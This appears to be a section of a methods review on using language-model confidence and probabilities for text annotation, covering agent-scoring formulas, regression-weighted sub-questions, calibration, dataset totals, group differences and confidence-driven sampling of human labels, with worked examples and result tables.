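*AdaRubric* also reports a gain from confidence weighting, but its "confidence" measures relevance rather than the chance that a label is right. The method scores an AI agent, a model that carries out a task in several steps. For each step and each criterion, a second model gives a rating from 1 to 5 and a number from 0 to 1 for how relevant the step is to the criterion. For example, a step in which the agent only thinks about what to do next has low relevance to a criterion about using tools correctly. A step's relevance doesn't determine how sure the second model is about the rating.

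The printed formula for the score on criterion *j* is

$$\bar s_j=\frac{\sum_k s_{kj}\,c_{kj}\,w_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where *s* is the rating of step *k*, *c* is its relevance and *w* is a weight that favours later steps. The relevance appears in the numerator but not in the denominator, so low relevance lowers the score instead of reducing the step's influence. Suppose an agent takes four steps and gets the top rating of 5 for each, with relevances of 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. If the steps have equal weight, the agent scores 5 × 1.6/4, or 2.0 out of 5. By default, the method rejects any agent run that scores below 2.5 on a criterion, so it would reject this one. Including relevance in the denominator gives the correct score of 5.

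The appendix has a different formula, which does include relevance in the denominator. The appendix's argument that the weights are optimal applies only to that formula. It is unclear from the paper which formula produced the results.

Rao and Callison-Burch make the same choice explicit for criteria that a model marks as impossible to assess. Their software can skip such a criterion, which removes it from both the numerator and the denominator, or count it as zero. A response with two passes and one such criterion scores 1 if the criterion is skipped and 0.67 if it counts as zero. The software can also give partial credit, which is closer to using a probability.

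*AdaRubric* attributes a 0.03 gain in correlation with human rankings to confidence weighting. On web-browsing tasks, the correlation was 0.72 without the weighting and 0.75 with it but without a later filtering step. The full method, with both, reached 0.79. If the version that scored 0.72 included the filter, the weighting added 0.07, though the order of the results suggests that it didn't. The paper also gives a correlation of 0.71 for what appears to be the same unfiltered version that scored 0.75, and this difference of 0.04 is larger than the claimed gain.

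Some evidence suggests that ratings of more relevant steps are more reliable. Over three runs, these ratings tended to vary less (the correlation between relevance and a rating's distance from its average was −0.31). That makes weighting by relevance sensible, but a rating can be the same in every run and still be wrong.

### Learning how much each question should count

A project with enough checked items can use them to estimate how important each attribute is. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) broke yes-or-no classification tasks into ten smaller questions, each answered in a separate query with a score from 0 to 1. They combined the ten scores either by averaging them or by logistic regression, which fits a weight for each question using labelled examples.

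The table shows how well the combined scores ranked the items, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve and averaged over the models. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores the share of positive items, which is between 0.62 and 0.66 here.

| Task | Average | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | 0.844 | 0.857 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.462 | 0.912 |
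| PubMedQA (biomedical questions) | 0.813 | 0.835 |

Averaging was worse than guessing on MNLI because a yes should have raised the score for some questions and lowered it for others. The score was meant to be high when the second sentence did not follow from the first, but one of the ten questions asked whether the meaning of the first implied the second. Regression gave that question a large negative weight. In a separate check, reversing such questions by hand before averaging raised the result from 0.51 to 0.82, so the size of the weights mattered as well as their sign.

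Even when a regression learned how to weight the ten questions, their combined score rarely beat one direct question. The models' stated confidence in a single answer, converted to the probability of a positive label, ranked items better than the regression in most of the 25 combinations of model and task. The regression did better in only four. Using the regression instead of the direct question raised the ranking measure from 0.799 to 0.905 for Llama 3.1 8B on MNLI, but lowered it from 0.953 to 0.667 for GPT-4.1-mini on PubMedQA. If a score is meant to predict one known outcome, a researcher should first try asking the model for that outcome directly.

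Combining the questions gave finer scores. The regression scores had a median of 228 distinct levels across a test set. Stated confidence had a median of six, and a median of 58% of items shared the most common one. A moderator who can read only the most worrying 10% of posts needs a score fine enough to separate them from the rest. Asking the model for three decimal places is no substitute, because the extra digits made the ranking worse in all six combinations that Sun and colleagues tried.

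Each question has a fixed regression weight, like an importance weight. Sun and colleagues didn't compare the scores from 0 to 1 with plain yes-or-no answers to the same ten questions, so the experiment doesn't show how much the confidence in each answer contributed.

### Attributes joined by "and", "or" and "neither"

Some decisions combine attributes by a rule instead of a sum. A moderator might remove a post only if it is hostile and isn't quoting someone else. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (Junias and Pacheco, 2026) studied multiple-choice questions with this structure. One asks what you would use to write on a whiteboard, and the options include "a marker and chalk" and "a marker and a dry-erase pen". Other options use "or" or "neither … nor", and exactly one of the four is right.

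Their method asks the model about each item separately, so the model never sees the combined options. A program then chooses the set of labels with the highest total probability among those that make exactly one option right. Reversing a label that has probability *p* lowers the total by 2*p* − 1, so the program reverses doubtful labels first. Confidence works well as a weight here because the requirement that exactly one option be right connects the labels. If two options look right, at least one label must be wrong, and it is reasonable to suspect the one the model is least confident in.

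Junias and Pacheco compared four sources of confidence. In the first, the model chose between "the item fits" and "the item doesn't fit", and they read the probability of each choice. In the second, the model judged each statement separately as true or false. The third was agreement among five repeated choices, and the fourth was the model's own rating, from 0 to 10, of its confidence in each statement. The table gives macro-F1, which is almost identical to accuracy here, on questions about a passage.

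| Model | Probability of the choice | Probability of "true" | Agreement | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.2 | 37.6 | 47.8 | 37.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 72.5 | 67.8 | 68.6 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2 | 66.8 | 66.9 | 48.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 79.8 | 79.4 | 75.7 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.4 | 84.0 | 76.3 | 78.6 |

Stated confidence was the worst source for three of the five models and tied for worst for a fourth. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, it was 19 and 30 points behind the probability of "true", although both methods had the model judge the same two statements. For the largest model, stated confidence did much better and beat agreement, so the problem may be smaller in today's leading models. But on a second dataset of common-sense questions, it was last for the largest model too, at 72.4 compared with 75.0 for agreement.

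Two simpler ways of combining the probabilities gave almost the same results as each other. One multiplied them as if they were independent, so "a marker and chalk" got the product of the two probabilities. The other turned each probability into a yes-or-no label and then applied the rule. On the passage questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.7 with either one and 72.2 with the full method.

Probabilities still matter. On 65% of the questions, the yes-or-no labels implied that either no option or several options were right, and Junias and Pacheco used the probabilities to choose an answer. The two methods could differ only on the remaining 35%, where the labels already pointed to a single option.

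Calibration helped most when the options followed different rules. Junias and Pacheco adjusted each probability using known answers and its position among the other probabilities for the same question. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's overall result from 72.2 to 75.6, and its result on questions that mixed the three rules from 60.9 to 72.1. If a model answers "yes" too readily, four options with "and" all look better by similar amounts, so their order hardly changes. With mixed rules, the same bias makes options with "and" look better and options with "neither" look worse. Scores built from different criteria have the same problem. If one response gets points for what it includes and another loses points for what it should have omitted, a bias towards "yes" raises the first score and lowers the second.

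## Does weighting help when labels are totalled over a dataset?

Weighting a count by confidence can bias the total even when the confidence is perfectly calibrated. Confidence is more useful here as a probability to add up, or as a guide to which items people should check.

When a researcher needs a label for one post, the aim is to be right as often as possible. But for a total to be accurate, the number of posts wrongly labelled "hostile" has to be about the same as the number of hostile posts the model missed, so that the errors cancel.

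### Four ways to count 100 posts

Suppose a model labels 60 forum posts "hostile", each with a 0.6 probability of being right, and 40 posts "not hostile", each with a 0.9 probability of being right. If these probabilities are calibrated, we expect 36 posts in the first group and 4 in the second to be hostile, for a total of 40.

| Method | Calculation | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Count the labels | 60/100 | 60% |
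| Weight each label by its confidence | 36/(36 + 36) | 50% |
| Keep only labels with confidence above 0.8 | 0/40 | 0% |
| Add up the probabilities of "hostile" | (36 + 4)/100 | 40% |

Every label in this example is the more likely answer for its post, so no other set of labels would be right more often. The count is still 20 points too high, because 24 of the "hostile" labels are wrong and only 4 of the others are. Confidence weighting happens to move the estimate towards the truth. Log-odds weights, the best choice for a vote, move it too far, to 22%, because they give the ambiguous posts so little weight.

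Real classifiers can also be about equally good at labelling individual sentences but give very different totals. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, counted how often 19 values, such as security or achievement, appear in 14,569 sentences from news articles and party manifestos. They used a conventional trained classifier and varied the probability above which it labels a value as present. Two thresholds gave almost the same macro-F1, 0.335 and 0.336. With the first, the classifier counted 28% too many mentions of values. With the second, which was set to match how often human annotators used each label, it came within 1% of the right total. Totals from Gemma-2-9B, a small language model from 2024, ranged from 54% too low to 86% too high, depending on how the researchers prompted or trained it.

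Keeping only the confident labels is risky because the items left out may differ from the rest. A similar problem arises when a model declines to answer. In *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 inferred the race of North Carolina voters from their names. It labelled only half of them, and 89.3% of those labels were correct. It disproportionately failed to label older Black voters, so the Black voters who remained were too young on average. White voters were actually 4.3 years older than Black voters on average, and Haiku's labels overstated this difference by 6.0 years. Filling the gaps with another tool's labels removed the error from missing voters, but not the error from wrong labels.

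### When the probabilities are inflated

Adding up probabilities works only if they are calibrated. Suppose the model is right as often as before but states a confidence of 0.9 for every label. The sum is then 60 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.1, or 58 hostile posts instead of 40. As the stated confidence approaches 1, the sum approaches the plain count of 60. If a model states the same high confidence for every label, adding up its probabilities is therefore hardly better than counting its labels.

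A researcher can correct this by checking a random sample of each label. If 60% of the "hostile" labels and 90% of the others are right, the estimate is again 40. This correction uses only the two accuracy rates, not the confidence in individual labels.

Even small calibration errors can distort totals for rare attributes. Yeste and Rosso's classifier had a calibration error of 0.012, but the average of its probabilities overstated the number of mentions by 14%. A typical value appears in about 3% of sentences, so an excess of 0.4 percentage points produces an error of that size. Recalibrating the probabilities on labelled sentences made the total exact. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) instead obtained well-calibrated probabilities by training a small classifier on a language model's labels.

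### Differences between groups

Adding up a model's probabilities can give the right total for a dataset even when the estimates for groups within it are wrong. Suppose 20% of posts are hostile in one forum and 40% in another of the same size, and the model can't tell hostile posts from harmless ones, so it gives every post a 0.3 probability of being hostile. These probabilities are calibrated over the two forums together and give the right total, but they put the share of hostile posts at 30% in both forums.

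In the data from Yeste and Rosso, averaging calibrated probabilities shrank the differences between manifestos and news to 66% of their true size, and the differences between source languages to 37%. Counting labels with the matched thresholds kept them at 96% and 58%. Correcting each group with its own human-labelled documents worked best. With about 58 documents per language, this detected 86% of the clear differences between languages, compared with 49% for the matched counts.

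Weighting by probability also did worse than using labels for one of the differences that Pipal and colleagues measured. The true gap between the shares of Black and White voters registered as Democrats was 52.9 percentage points. Using labels understated this gap by 36% to 65%, depending on the tool, while weighting every voter by the probability of belonging to each group understated it by 58% to 81%. If a tool gives a Black voter a 0.4 probability of being White, that voter's registration counts partly towards the White average, which pulls the two averages together.

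### Confidence-driven inference

Confidence can also decide where human effort goes. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, call their method confidence-driven inference. It has four steps:

1. The model labels every text. In a second request, it states the probability that its label is right.
2. People label some of the texts, and a small program learns from these to predict the model's error from its stated confidence. The researchers retrain the program as more human labels arrive.
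3. Each text gets a chance of human labelling proportional to the square root of its predicted squared error, and a random draw decides whether a person labels it.
4. The estimate starts from the model's labels and adds a correction for every text that a person labelled.

For a share, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat H_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{H_i-\lambda\hat H_i}{\pi_i}$$

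where *Ĥᵢ* is the model's label (1 for "hostile", 0 for "not hostile"), *Hᵢ* is the human label, *πᵢ* is the chance of human labelling, and *S* is the set of texts that people labelled. The number *λ* sets how far the estimate relies on the model. The researchers choose the value between 0 and 1 that minimises the estimated error, a step called power tuning. At 0, the estimate ignores the model's labels.

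In the example of 100 posts, suppose *λ* = 1 and the budget covers about 32 human labels. The model's "hostile" labels are wrong 40% of the time and its "not hostile" labels 10%. The square roots of these error rates differ by a factor of two, so each "hostile" post gets a 0.4 chance of a human label and each of the others a 0.2 chance. On average, people check 24 "hostile" labels and find 9.6 wrong. Each error counts as 2.5 posts (1/0.4), which takes 24 off the count. They also check an average of 8 "not hostile" labels and find 0.8 wrong. Each of these errors counts as 5 posts (1/0.2), which adds 4. The model's count was 60, so the corrected estimate averages 60 − 24 + 4 = 40.

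The answer is still 40 on average even if the model is more confident in the labels it more often gets wrong. Suppose the chance of human labelling is 0.2 for the "hostile" posts and 0.5 for the others, which also comes to 32 human labels. On average, people now find 4.8 wrong "hostile" labels, each standing for 5 posts, and 2 wrong labels among the others, each standing for 2. The corrections are again −24 and +4, but the count is less precise. Its standard error is 10.0 posts, compared with 7.2 under the earlier chances and 7.7 if every post has the same chance. Intervals remain valid in large samples because they depend on the random draw and its known chances, which the researcher controls.

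Confidence that predicts error poorly can therefore waste human labels. If an overconfident model leads the researcher to give a post a 0.01 chance of being labelled, and the post is drawn, any mistake the model made on it is counted 100 times. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) showed this problem in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, using survey data on a presidential candidate's approval and a prediction model trained on too little data. Choosing people to survey by the model's uncertainty gave less precise estimates than choosing them uniformly, although the intervals still had the intended coverage. Moving the chances towards uniform, by an amount that depends on how well uncertainty predicts error, gave more precise estimates than either method.

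### What confidence contributed

Gligorić and colleagues tested their method with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 on five estimates. Two are the effects of hedging and of words such as "we" on the perceived politeness of 5,480 online requests. The third is an odds ratio relating headlines' wording to their stance on global warming, and the last two are the shares of left-leaning and right-leaning texts among 2,000 news articles. The table shows how many more human labels an estimate based only on human labels would need to match the method's precision with 500. In the comparison method, every text is equally likely to be labelled by a human.

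| Estimate | GPT-4o, by confidence | GPT-4o, equal chances | GPT-3.5, by confidence | GPT-3.5, equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness: hedging | 30% | −17% | 32% | −12% |
| Politeness: "we" | 319% | −8% | 321% | −6% |
| Stance on global warming | 103% | 14% | 83% | −11% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | 30% | 21% | 17% | 4% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | 64% | 61% | 23% | 11% |

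With GPT-4o, the method needed about 250 to 750 human labels to match the precision of 1,000, which is at least 25% fewer. The reduction could be smaller with GPT-3.5, since a gain of 17% means about 15% fewer labels. The method's intervals were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time, and they contained it in 91% to 97% of trials. Intervals from GPT-4o's labels alone contained it in 90% of trials for right-leaning articles, but in only 0% to 69% for the other estimates. The 0% was for stance, where GPT-4o's labels put the odds ratio on the wrong side of 1 even though the model agreed with people more than in the other two settings.

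Most of the advantage over giving every item an equal chance of human labelling may have little to do with confidence. The equal-chance method had no power tuning, which explains how it could do worse than human labels alone. For politeness, the chance of human labelling also depended on whether the request contained the wording under study. The two shares are the estimates closest to an ordinary total, and for them the advantage with GPT-4o was only 9 and 3 points, some of which may come from power tuning.

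A test with uninformative confidence scores supports the same conclusion. Gligorić and colleagues added random noise to the stance confidences until right and wrong labels barely differed in average confidence (*p* = 0.06). The gain fell only from 43.5% to 40.9%, and the intervals still contained the right answer in 94% of trials. The comparison method lost 3.5%. If confidence doesn't predict errors, the program in step 2 should learn this and give the texts similar chances of being selected, while power tuning still makes good use of the labels.

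Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, isolated the value of confidence more cleanly. They asked three models for the probability of every category, then analysed the same output twice, once with all the probabilities and once with only the most likely category. They estimated differences between groups, such as how much more often hate speech appears on Twitter than on Reddit. The table gives the typical error for hate speech, in percentage points, before and after a simple correction with 300 human-labelled comments.

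| Model | Probabilities, uncorrected | Labels, uncorrected | Probabilities, corrected | Labels, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.62 | 4.86 | 5.78 | 5.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.16 | 5.51 | 4.84 | 5.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.84 | 3.26 | 5.62 | 6.25 |

Across three datasets, adding up the uncorrected probabilities gave a lower error than adding up the labels in five of nine cases, but Qwen's probabilities gave a higher error every time. After human labels were used to remove the bias in the probabilities, they gave a lower error in all nine cases, by 3% to 21%.

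The correction didn't always reduce the error. Human labels alone gave an error of 5.23 points on hate speech, lower than five of the six corrected figures in the table, because the simple correction has no power tuning and can add more noise than it removes. When given the probabilities, a version that learned from the human labels how to use the model's output had a lower error than human labels alone in all nine cases. With that version, keeping the probabilities reduced the error by only 0.6% to 4%.

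### Averages of graded scores

For an attribute measured on a scale, such as how negative a political advertisement is, the equivalent of adding up probabilities is averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If a model gives probability 0.5 to a score of 6, 0.3 to 7 and 0.2 to 8, the most likely score is 6, but the weighted average is 6.7.

Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, tested weighting on the negativity of advertisements, fear of immigration in survey answers, and grandstanding in congressional hearings. Five open-weight models rated each text from 1 to 9. The weighted average beat the single score in all but one combination of model and prompt for advertisements and grandstanding, and in most combinations for immigration. They report this in a footnote and don't give the size of the improvement.

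Their detailed results compare weighted scores with a method in which the model repeatedly chooses the more extreme of two texts. The table gives each method's rank correlation with scores derived from human comparisons, using prompts with five examples.

| Model | Advertisements, pairs | Advertisements, weighted score | Grandstanding, pairs | Grandstanding, weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
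| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

The weighted scores ranked texts better for every model, but an average over a dataset also depends on the level of the scores. Llama 3.3 70B's typical error for advertisements, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.25 with weighted scores and 0.19 with pairs. The model put nearly all its probability on one score, so weighting hardly changed its ratings, which stayed bunched near 0, 0.9 and 1. Qwen 2.5 72B ranked the advertisements about as well as Llama did, but its error was 0.17.

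This method also needs probabilities that a service may not return. When Licht and colleagues tried GPT-4o, OpenAI's service returned only the 20 most likely tokens, and for more than 90% of texts at least one of the nine scores was missing. Asking the model to write out a probability for every score, as Wang and Li did for categories, avoids this problem but relies on the model's stated confidence.
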